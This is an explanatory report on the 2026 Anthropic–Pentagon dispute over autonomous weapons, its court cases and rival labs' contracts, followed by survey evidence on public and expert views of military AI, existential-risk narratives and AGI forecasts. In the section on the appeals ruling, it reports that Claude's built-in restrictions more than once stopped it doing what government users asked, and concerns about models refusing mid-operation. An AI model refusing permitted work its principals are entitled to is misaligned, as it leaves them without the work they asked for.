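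The weakest part of Amodei's argument is his distinction between full and partial autonomy. He called partly autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy, and listed operational planning among the military tasks that Claude already performed. But a model that is too unreliable to choose a target is just as unreliable when it recommends one, although a person can then catch the mistake. The distinction therefore holds only where that person has enough time and information to disagree with the software. The Israeli officers who described spending 20 seconds on each name had little chance of catching many mistakes.

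### Who should decide?

Michael first replied publicly by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). He made a more serious case in a podcast interview, which the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. Michael said that when the Pentagon buys an aircraft from Boeing, Boeing does not tell it where to fly.

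The principle that the Pentagon, not its vendors, should decide how the military lawfully uses AI is sound, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a commander who orders an unlawful strike can face a court martial. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

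The Boeing comparison helps the Pentagon less than Michael suggested. Aircraft makers do not choose destinations, but they do say how fast and how heavily loaded an aircraft can safely fly. Amodei's claim that Claude cannot reliably select targets is closer to such a limit. However, an air force can exceed a maker's safety limit in an emergency and take responsibility for the result, whereas ignoring a contractual ban would also break its agreement.

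CDR Salamander, who served with the NATO-led force in Kabul, compares Anthropic's terms to the conditions allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. He writes that a district might have 2,500 soldiers, of whom planners could send only 100 on combat missions. Such conditions are a burden, but a restriction that takes effect without warning in the middle of a battle is far worse, because planners can work around two prohibitions they know about in advance.

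Michael recalls finding 25 pages of restrictions from Anthropic, including one against using its AI for missile defence. He says he asked the company's leaders about a swarm of drones approaching a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, and they thought they could work on that. When he asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave him two minutes to respond, he says, they told him to call them.

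Michael says that 20 people heard this and that Anthropic later denied it. In a sworn declaration, he said more soberly that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call for permission in real time for any exception to a prohibition. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic gave a bad answer, because nobody can negotiate an exception in two minutes.

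But shooting down missiles and drones is the oldest and least controversial job for an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's directive exempts much of it from senior review. The targets have nobody on board, so the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" may not cover this use. A system that a person watches and can stop also falls outside Amodei's definition of full autonomy. A clause that expressly allowed defence against uncrewed weapons might have addressed Michael's examples without giving up the limit on attacking people.

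### Did the Pentagon want such weapons?

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in a post that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (quoted in Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands*). He added that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal.

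Parnell did not define human involvement. The crew that launches a Harpy is also involved, so his assurance could be true even if the department bought weapons that choose their own targets. The department's later budget request and its new Autonomous Warfare Command show that it wants many more autonomous machines. Neither shows that it meant to have Claude select targets, and none of the facts Lin set out points to such a plan.

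If the department had no such plan, accepting the clause would have changed little in practice. It refused on the grounds that no company should have a veto, and one company's exception might encourage others to ask for more. But Anthropic would then also have gained little from the clause, unless it expected the department to change its mind. The company evidently did not trust the assurance. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the Pentagon's final offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

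A promise to use Claude only lawfully is also a weaker safeguard for weapons than it sounds. The Pentagon's directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, and the president can order it rewritten, as he did three months after the dispute. Toropin and O'Brien note that Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in 2025, saying he did not want lawyers who act as "roadblocks". Other laws still apply, including the laws of war, but they give commanders and their lawyers wide discretion to decide which uses of an autonomous weapon are lawful.

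### The supply-chain designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and told his department to designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

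Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March to justify the formal designation, which followed the next day. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Claude could degrade as new data arrived, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The district court found that the company could do neither, because a deployed model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's opaque model.

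The Pentagon was therefore also citing unreliability, but as a reason to exclude a supplier, whereas Amodei had cited it as a reason to limit a task. Michael mainly feared what a hostile company might do, a concern that would not apply to a supplier he trusted. But every large model has hidden biases and is vulnerable to manipulation, and if these weaknesses make Claude unsafe for planning, they make any such model a poor choice for selecting targets.

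On 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Two courts, two answers

A Lawfare reporter explained that Anthropic had to sue twice because the department had used two laws, and challenges under one of them must go directly to the appeals court in Washington. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the groups that filed briefs supporting Anthropic there, including former service secretaries, retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians.

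In the early rulings, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation because it was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The final rulings came within a month of each other. Reuters' report on the second, published by Defense News as *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) describe how far the judges disagreed.

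| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | A law first passed in 2010 against sabotage by an "adversary" | A supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No basis to suspect covert sabotage | "Ample support" for the department's view |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
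| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott struck down | Second designation upheld |

Lin thought the government's own conduct undermined its case. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called Anthropic a danger to it. In April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a newer model. Lin wrote that openly refusing contract terms was nothing like the hidden sabotage the older law addressed.

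Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, gave more weight to the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. According to Stanciuc, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

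Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In her March ruling, as excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin said it was not for her to decide whether the company or the department should judge what is safe. She added that everyone agreed the department was free to stop buying Claude.

The department has largely stopped using Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a hurried migration to other companies' models, and the department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).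 A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported for DefenseScoop in October 2026.

On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The court had apparently still not answered by early December. For now, the military and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work covered by the 2018 law, but Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's boycott are void.

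### AI and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. The phase-out had barely begun, so Claude was still on military systems. It had been part of the Maven Smart System, the software American forces use to find and manage targets, until the Pentagon removed it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that the military acknowledged using AI in the campaign and said people made the final decisions.

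That is good evidence that AI helped with the war, but much weaker evidence about how targets were chosen, because "advanced AI tools" could mean anything from summarising intercepted messages to proposing what to bomb. It does not show which strikes, if any, began with a suggestion from Claude, or how often officers rejected the software's proposals.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The official cited in Steckler's Carnegie study said that Maven with a language model could help process 5,000 targets a day. If that figure is accurate and applied to Iran, a rough estimate is that forces struck 7 per cent as many targets as the system could help process. Officers may have rejected most candidate targets after careful review, or commanders may have had too few aircraft and bombs to strike more.

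None of this would have broken Anthropic's terms if people really approved the strikes, because the company's limit concerned weapons with no human in the loop, not decision-support software. Michael's memorandum accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning how the military had used Claude during an operation, but this was apparently before the war with Iran. The district court traced the complaint to one executive's comment to a software vendor, and found that Amodei had told the department before 27 February that he did not object to that use.

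According to available descriptions, the largest American use of AI in targeting that year was of a kind that both Anthropic and the Pentagon considered acceptable. They argued over fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon said it did not want, while software that speeds up targeting was already in service.

### What other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. By the end of February, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had contracts that allowed all lawful purposes, according to Nolan, and xAI had also agreed to work in some classified settings. Google also had a Pentagon contract. Toropin and O'Brien describe Anthropic as the last of the four companies not to supply a new internal military network, but do not say what terms on weapons Google had accepted.

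More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging their leaders to follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff on 26 February that he would push for the same two limits in negotiations over classified work.

OpenAI signed a new contract the following night. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, AI commentator thezvi writes that OpenAI claimed the same red lines as Anthropic but seems to have accepted wording that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless. He thinks OpenAI considers anything that would cross its red lines already illegal, so it could agree to all lawful uses and still keep its limits. His interpretation is based on public statements, not the full contract.

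If he is right, the two companies disagreed about who interprets the limit. OpenAI's limit would depend on the government's reading of the law, and would loosen if the law did. Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, so OpenAI's approach makes some sense there. It is far less convincing for autonomous weapons, which American policy explicitly allows. Anthropic's clause would have stayed in force even if the law changed, but the company could not see whether the department was obeying it.

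OpenAI and the department also announced a technical "safety layer". In a memorandum to his staff that the press later published, Amodei called it "safety theater". A technical barrier could stop a forbidden use as it happened, which Anthropic's contract could not. But Judge Katsas worried about a model refusing in the middle of an operation, and a commander will see any limit that works without the Pentagon's cooperation as a possible malfunction.

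Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of weapons that Amodei considered unsafe, but it did little to delay such weapons, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers within months. The employees had warned of this in their letter, writing that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in".

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Neither Amodei, in his statement, nor the Pentagon gave a figure for how accurate a model must be before anyone lets it choose a target. Hegseth said the department would judge models by whether they are "factually accurate, mission relevant" and free of ideological limits on lawful uses, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. The department's directive sets no accuracy figure either.

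A shared standard would first have to define what counts as a failure. Amodei was worried about a weapon that attacks the wrong people, while Michael and Katsas were worried about one that does nothing when soldiers need it. Both are failures of reliability, but making a model more cautious usually reduces the first kind and increases the second. One overall accuracy score would therefore obscure the choice the two sides were really arguing about. A useful standard would set separate limits for wrongful attacks and refusals, and probably different limits for a missile over the sea and a man in a street.

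It would also take many tests. If the two sides agreed on a limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000, testers would need to see a system make about 3,000 attack decisions in a row without a wrongful one to be 95 per cent confident that it met the limit. Even then, a system with exactly that error rate would have a 5 per cent chance of passing. A limit of one in 100 would require about 300 decisions. The tests would also have to resemble a real war, in which the enemy is trying to deceive the system.

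Language models make such testing harder because Anthropic replaces a deployed Claude model with a newly trained one rather than updating it, so the testing would have to begin again with each new model. The Pentagon already does some of the testing it would need. The district court found that before the department approves a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers test the model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

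Comparing these weapons with people is probably the fairest basis for a standard, since Amodei objected that they lack the judgment "our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". The Pentagon would then have to measure how often its own crews attack the wrong target under the same conditions.

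## What surveys of the public and of AI specialists show

When more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Anthropic in February 2026, they went against the common assumption that the public fears killer robots because of films while people who know the technology do not. Surveys can test this assumption fairly well for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but much less well for machines that turn against people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that AGI was almost absent from them.

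### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots*. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and the uses in each group differed in how much the AI did by itself.

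The three non-lethal uses of AI were analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes during combat, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". People in every country rated this defence system the least appropriate of the six.

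The table gives the average ratings for three of the uses. The last column shows how strongly the same people agreed, also from 1 to 7, that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

| Country | Analysing satellite images | Suggesting attacks in combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 5.52 |
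| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 5.65 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 5.43 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 5.15 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 5.73 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.36 |

Only the British average for the defence system fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the researchers' remark that Britain fell below it makes sense only if it is 4. On average, people in eight of the nine countries therefore leaned slightly towards accepting a machine that kills without anyone approving the attack.

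The German average of 4.15, near the middle of the seven-point scale, probably hides strong disagreement, with many people accepting such a system and many rejecting it. The answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.91, close to the 2.0 that would result if equal numbers of people had chosen each point.

The share of respondents who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from about 7 per cent in China to 28 per cent in France. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the averages probably overstate acceptance a little. The sample left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have much closer experience of these weapons.

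Respondents were more comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes, rating it from 4.67 in Britain to 5.41 in China. The question did not mention how carefully anyone would check those targets. According to the Israeli officers, such software can leave a person with almost nothing to decide, yet the public seems to find it less troubling than a weapon that acts alone. Biały and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the military, where people were more supportive of AI that helps human judgment than of AI that replaces it. Most people have no way of knowing whether a targeting program helps human judgment or replaces it in practice.

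### Who accepts military AI

Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes go with support. They estimated how people's ratings vary with each attitude when their other attitudes, age, gender, education and country stay the same, and standardised the effects so that attitudes could be compared. Each figure below is the difference in rating, in points on the seven-point scale, between two otherwise similar people who are one standard deviation apart on that attitude. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average respondent and one who holds the attitude more strongly than five people in six.

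| Attitude | Average of all six uses | Autonomous lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| AI carries serious risks | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Machines must not make life-and-death decisions | −0.02 | −0.17 |

People who objected in principle to lethal autonomy were hardly less supportive of military AI overall, and the difference (−0.02) is too small to distinguish from zero. That figure averages their slightly higher support for the non-lethal uses (+0.04) and their lower support for the lethal ones (−0.08). The difference was much larger for the autonomous lethal use by itself (−0.17), though still modest on a seven-point scale. The researchers had not planned this last analysis in advance, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than the rest, but the estimate is clearly different from zero.

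Even for the autonomous system, a person's general opinion of AI mattered about four times as much as their moral objection to machines that kill. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with smart toasters might shape views of military AI more than fear of killer robots does. They did not measure experience with such devices, and a survey taken at one time cannot establish causes. Still, people who know little about weapons seem to rely on their general opinion of AI.

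People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept its military use, including the autonomous weapon, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. The questions about risk covered unemployment, loss of control over our lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Average agreement that unchecked AI could pose such existential threats ranged from 4.85 in Italy to 5.65 in France, so the worry is common. People who see more risk may think their own country must not leave a dangerous technology to its enemies. They may also simply regard AI as powerful, for good and ill.

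The *Terminator* films do not seem to turn the general public against military AI. Soldiers might be different, but the doubts they express also sound practical. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that American service members questioned the merits of fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a major power. Their trust in the machines depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness, and regulation.

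### Why other polls found majorities against

Campaigners usually cite much less favourable figures. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an average of 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent had no opinion. Ipsos interviewed 20,505 people online between November 2020 and January 2021. Its 2018 poll, published as *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), had almost the same result, while opposition in a January 2017 poll was 56 per cent. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 2020 poll, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), and Ipsos also ran the 2018 poll for the campaign.

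In the 2018 poll, 72 per cent of Germans opposed the weapons and 14 per cent supported them, while 60 per cent of Chinese respondents were opposed. A little over seven years later, the average respondent in each country was on the accepting side of the midpoint. Ipsos collected the answers each time, so a difference between polling companies cannot explain the change.

However, the questions were very different. Ipsos first told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons. It then described them as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones, for which humans do both. The description is accurate, but mentioning the review reminds people that the weapons might be immoral or illegal just before they give their opinion. Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system and called its targets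 "enemy units", which makes a soldier under attack easier to picture than a mistake.

Opinion may also have changed, because Russia invaded Ukraine between the two sets of polls. The last column of the country table suggests that wording alone could account for most of the gap. In early 2026, the same people who rated the defence system fairly appropriate also agreed, in every country, that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. In China the two averages were identical, at 4.98. Respondents agreed even more strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. People tend to agree with survey statements, so these averages are probably a little high, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

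Respondents' answers may be consistent, since someone can object to a machine that hunts people and accept one that protects a base. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction by exempting some defensive weapons from senior review. But that exemption does not cover weapons that fire at people, whereas "enemy units" in the survey question would normally include soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have brought out the moral objection more strongly.

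Asking about a treaty, by contrast, produces higher figures. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their governments should work for a ban, again on behalf of the campaign. Almost three in four said yes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). Swissinfo's *Poll* puts support in the Netherlands at 80 per cent, compared with the 68 per cent of Dutch respondents who had told Ipsos the year before that they opposed the weapons. Some people with no strong feelings about a weapon may still like a treaty that binds everyone.

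None of these figures invalidates the others as a measure of public opinion. A government that wants to know whether voters would tolerate an automatic gun on a ship should look at the defence question. If it is considering a weapon that searches a city for people to kill, the Ipsos result is a better guide.

In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 61 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Opponents could choose several reasons, and 66 per cent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 per cent that they would be subject to technical failures. About a quarter of all respondents (42 per cent of the 61 per cent) therefore opposed the weapons at least partly because, like the engineers, they worried about reliability.

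The published reasons for opposition do not include the fear that autonomous weapons might turn on their makers, so the polls cannot show how many people were picturing Skynet. They do show that most opponents had an objection that an engineer could not answer by saying Skynet is fiction.

### What AI specialists object to

A survey of AI researchers should show whether specialists are relaxed about autonomous weapons. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, including Horowitz and Kahn, surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They asked whether respondents would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on three military applications, and each person was asked about two of them.

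Of the researchers asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58 per cent were strongly opposed, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were −1.3 for the weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics. Researchers therefore objected most to machines that kill by themselves, as the public did in 2026, but did not reject military work as such.

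The team also asked researchers who opposed work on the weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Three-quarters said they would avoid the project, and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. This second group made up 31 per cent of all respondents, which implies that about three-quarters of the researchers were opposed to some degree. In a late 2018 Ipsos poll, 52 per cent of Americans opposed using such weapons. The questions differ, and many of the researchers were not American, but these figures give very little support to the idea that the public is frightened and specialists are unworried.

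The survey is better evidence of researchers' views than the 2015 open letter, which records only the views of people who chose to sign it. But only 17 per cent of the 3,030 people contacted took part, and they were more likely than the rest to work in universities. Respondents could also say they would resign without having to do so. When Google worked on Project Maven, about 3,000 employees signed a petition against it, but far fewer left.

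Distrust of the military may explain part of the result. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to develop AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public rated it at 1.56. A researcher might therefore oppose the weapons because of who would own them. That would be more a political judgment than a technical one, and knowing how neural networks fail does not make it more reliable.

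Researchers leaned towards nearer problems when asked about AI in general. They gave more weight than the public to preventing failures of critical AI systems and to the safety of self-driving cars, and less to aligning AI with human values. Still, 68 per cent wanted AI safety research, defined broadly to include making systems more robust, to have higher priority.

People who build AI in companies seem more open to defence work. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for CSET, a Washington research centre. They found that 38 per cent were positive about Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. Only 4 per cent of the people contacted replied, so the percentages are rough. They also have little bearing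 on autonomous weapons, because the battlefield project in the questionnaire involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers.

Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND put the question more directly to 1,178 software engineers from defence contractors, large Silicon Valley companies and leading computer science departments. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, reports that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. But they were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective uses, including intercepting unmanned weapons by force. Five years later, Jungherr and colleagues' respondents were also much more comfortable with defence than with killing machines in general.

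Nearly 90 per cent of these engineers thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, and more than three-quarters of each group regarded Russia and China as serious threats, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). The response rate was only 1.1 per cent, but it is difficult to blame the result on the sponsor, because a planning document for the study, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, lists two Pentagon offices as funders. Surveys funded by the campaign against killer robots and by the Pentagon both found majorities against machines that kill unsupervised.

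Some of the professionals in CSET's survey feared that working with the Pentagon would mean building "autonomous killer drones". CSET's commentary on the results gave this as an example of the misconceptions the department needed to dispel. The fear was wrong about most Pentagon projects, which had nothing to do with weapons. But the department's directive never prohibited such drones, so engineers who worried about where their work might lead understood the policy better than officials who said that a human was always in the loop.

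Specialists disagree much more about machines that turn against people. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts could describe the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk in their own words. One thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI. Another thought the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible. These are selected comments, so they cannot show how common either opinion is, but Andrew Ng's view is evidently not shared by his whole profession.

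### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Ng told the US Senate that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, a common complaint. The journal Nature made it too in a 2023 editorial, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that stories about superintelligence might draw attention from pressing issues. For years people on both sides argued about whether such talk is a distraction with hardly any evidence.

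Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

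Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read the headlines about existential risk should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

The headlines certainly affected people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on immediate harms was small and inconsistent:

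| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, in the second experiment, looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will appear to succeed by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Calculated from the published figures, the true effect in that experiment probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. The third experiment could therefore have missed a slight distraction, but probably not one as large as the second had suggested.

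In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Drawing on tests of campaign messages, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have little reason to play down a warning that works. Both findings suggest that critics overestimate how easily stories of doom come to dominate public thinking.

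The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper overstates their evidence. Participants read a handful of headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also rate every harm highly, so the ratings did not force them to choose between risks. The researchers also asked participants to rank the risks, which comes closer to a real choice, but based their conclusion on the ratings. Hoes told the University of Zurich, more cautiously, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

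The experiments used headlines about AI that threatens humanity, so they did not test whether talk of autonomous weapons makes people forget the unreliable software that armies already use. The 2020 Ipsos poll gives some reason to doubt that it does, since so many opponents of the weapons mentioned technical failures.

Ng's complaint was about Congress, which has a much tighter limit on its attention than someone filling in a questionnaire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites researchers who think influential agendas for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems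 has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential ones. This reasonably answers the claim that present harms have dropped out of sight, but those harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.

Attention to autonomous weapons may have helped in at least one case. The House Armed Services Committee extended rules on autonomous weapons to decision-support software in its 2026 draft of the defence bill, and those rules might not have existed without the long argument about killer robots.

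## Whether beliefs about AGI timelines explain the disagreement

Informed people may disagree about killer robots because they disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under this hypothesis, speakers think killer robots are distant because they think AGI is distant. If that is right, the people who discount killer robots should be those who expect AGI late, and their opinions should change when AGI forecasts change. Some step in their reasoning should also depend on AGI, because two beliefs can go together without one causing the other.

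Building an autonomous weapon doesn't require AGI, but a speaker may not know that, or may be thinking of a different machine. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre said that some people who hear the term picture "a Roomba with a gun on it" and others picture the Terminator. Someone who pictures the Terminator would reasonably expect autonomous weapons to be about as far off as AGI.

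### Forecasts of AGI from 2012 to 2026

AI specialists have been answering roughly the same question about human-level AI for over a decade. In a 2012–2013 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

In the best-known series of surveys, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that respondents gave this an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in 2022. In 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

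Andrew Ng's guess in 2015 that evil AI was hundreds of years away was therefore far from typical of his profession. His guess was about AI that turns evil, which might come later than AI that can do every task, but he argued that human-level AI itself needed ideas nobody had.

The researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the date for an even chance that machines could do every task was 2047, but the date for every job was 2116, 69 years later. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so most of that gap probably comes from how people think about the two questions. The format also mattered. Answers from respondents who gave probabilities for set years put an even chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away, while answers from those who gave years for set probabilities put it 17 years away. Any claim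 that a survey shows AGI to be near or distant therefore needs to specify the question.

The newest large expert forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

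| Survey | Who answered | What they forecast | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI experts | High-level machine intelligence | About 2040 to 2050 |
| 2016 | Conference researchers | Machines better at every task | 2061 |
| 2022 | Conference researchers | Machines better at every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | Conference researchers | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
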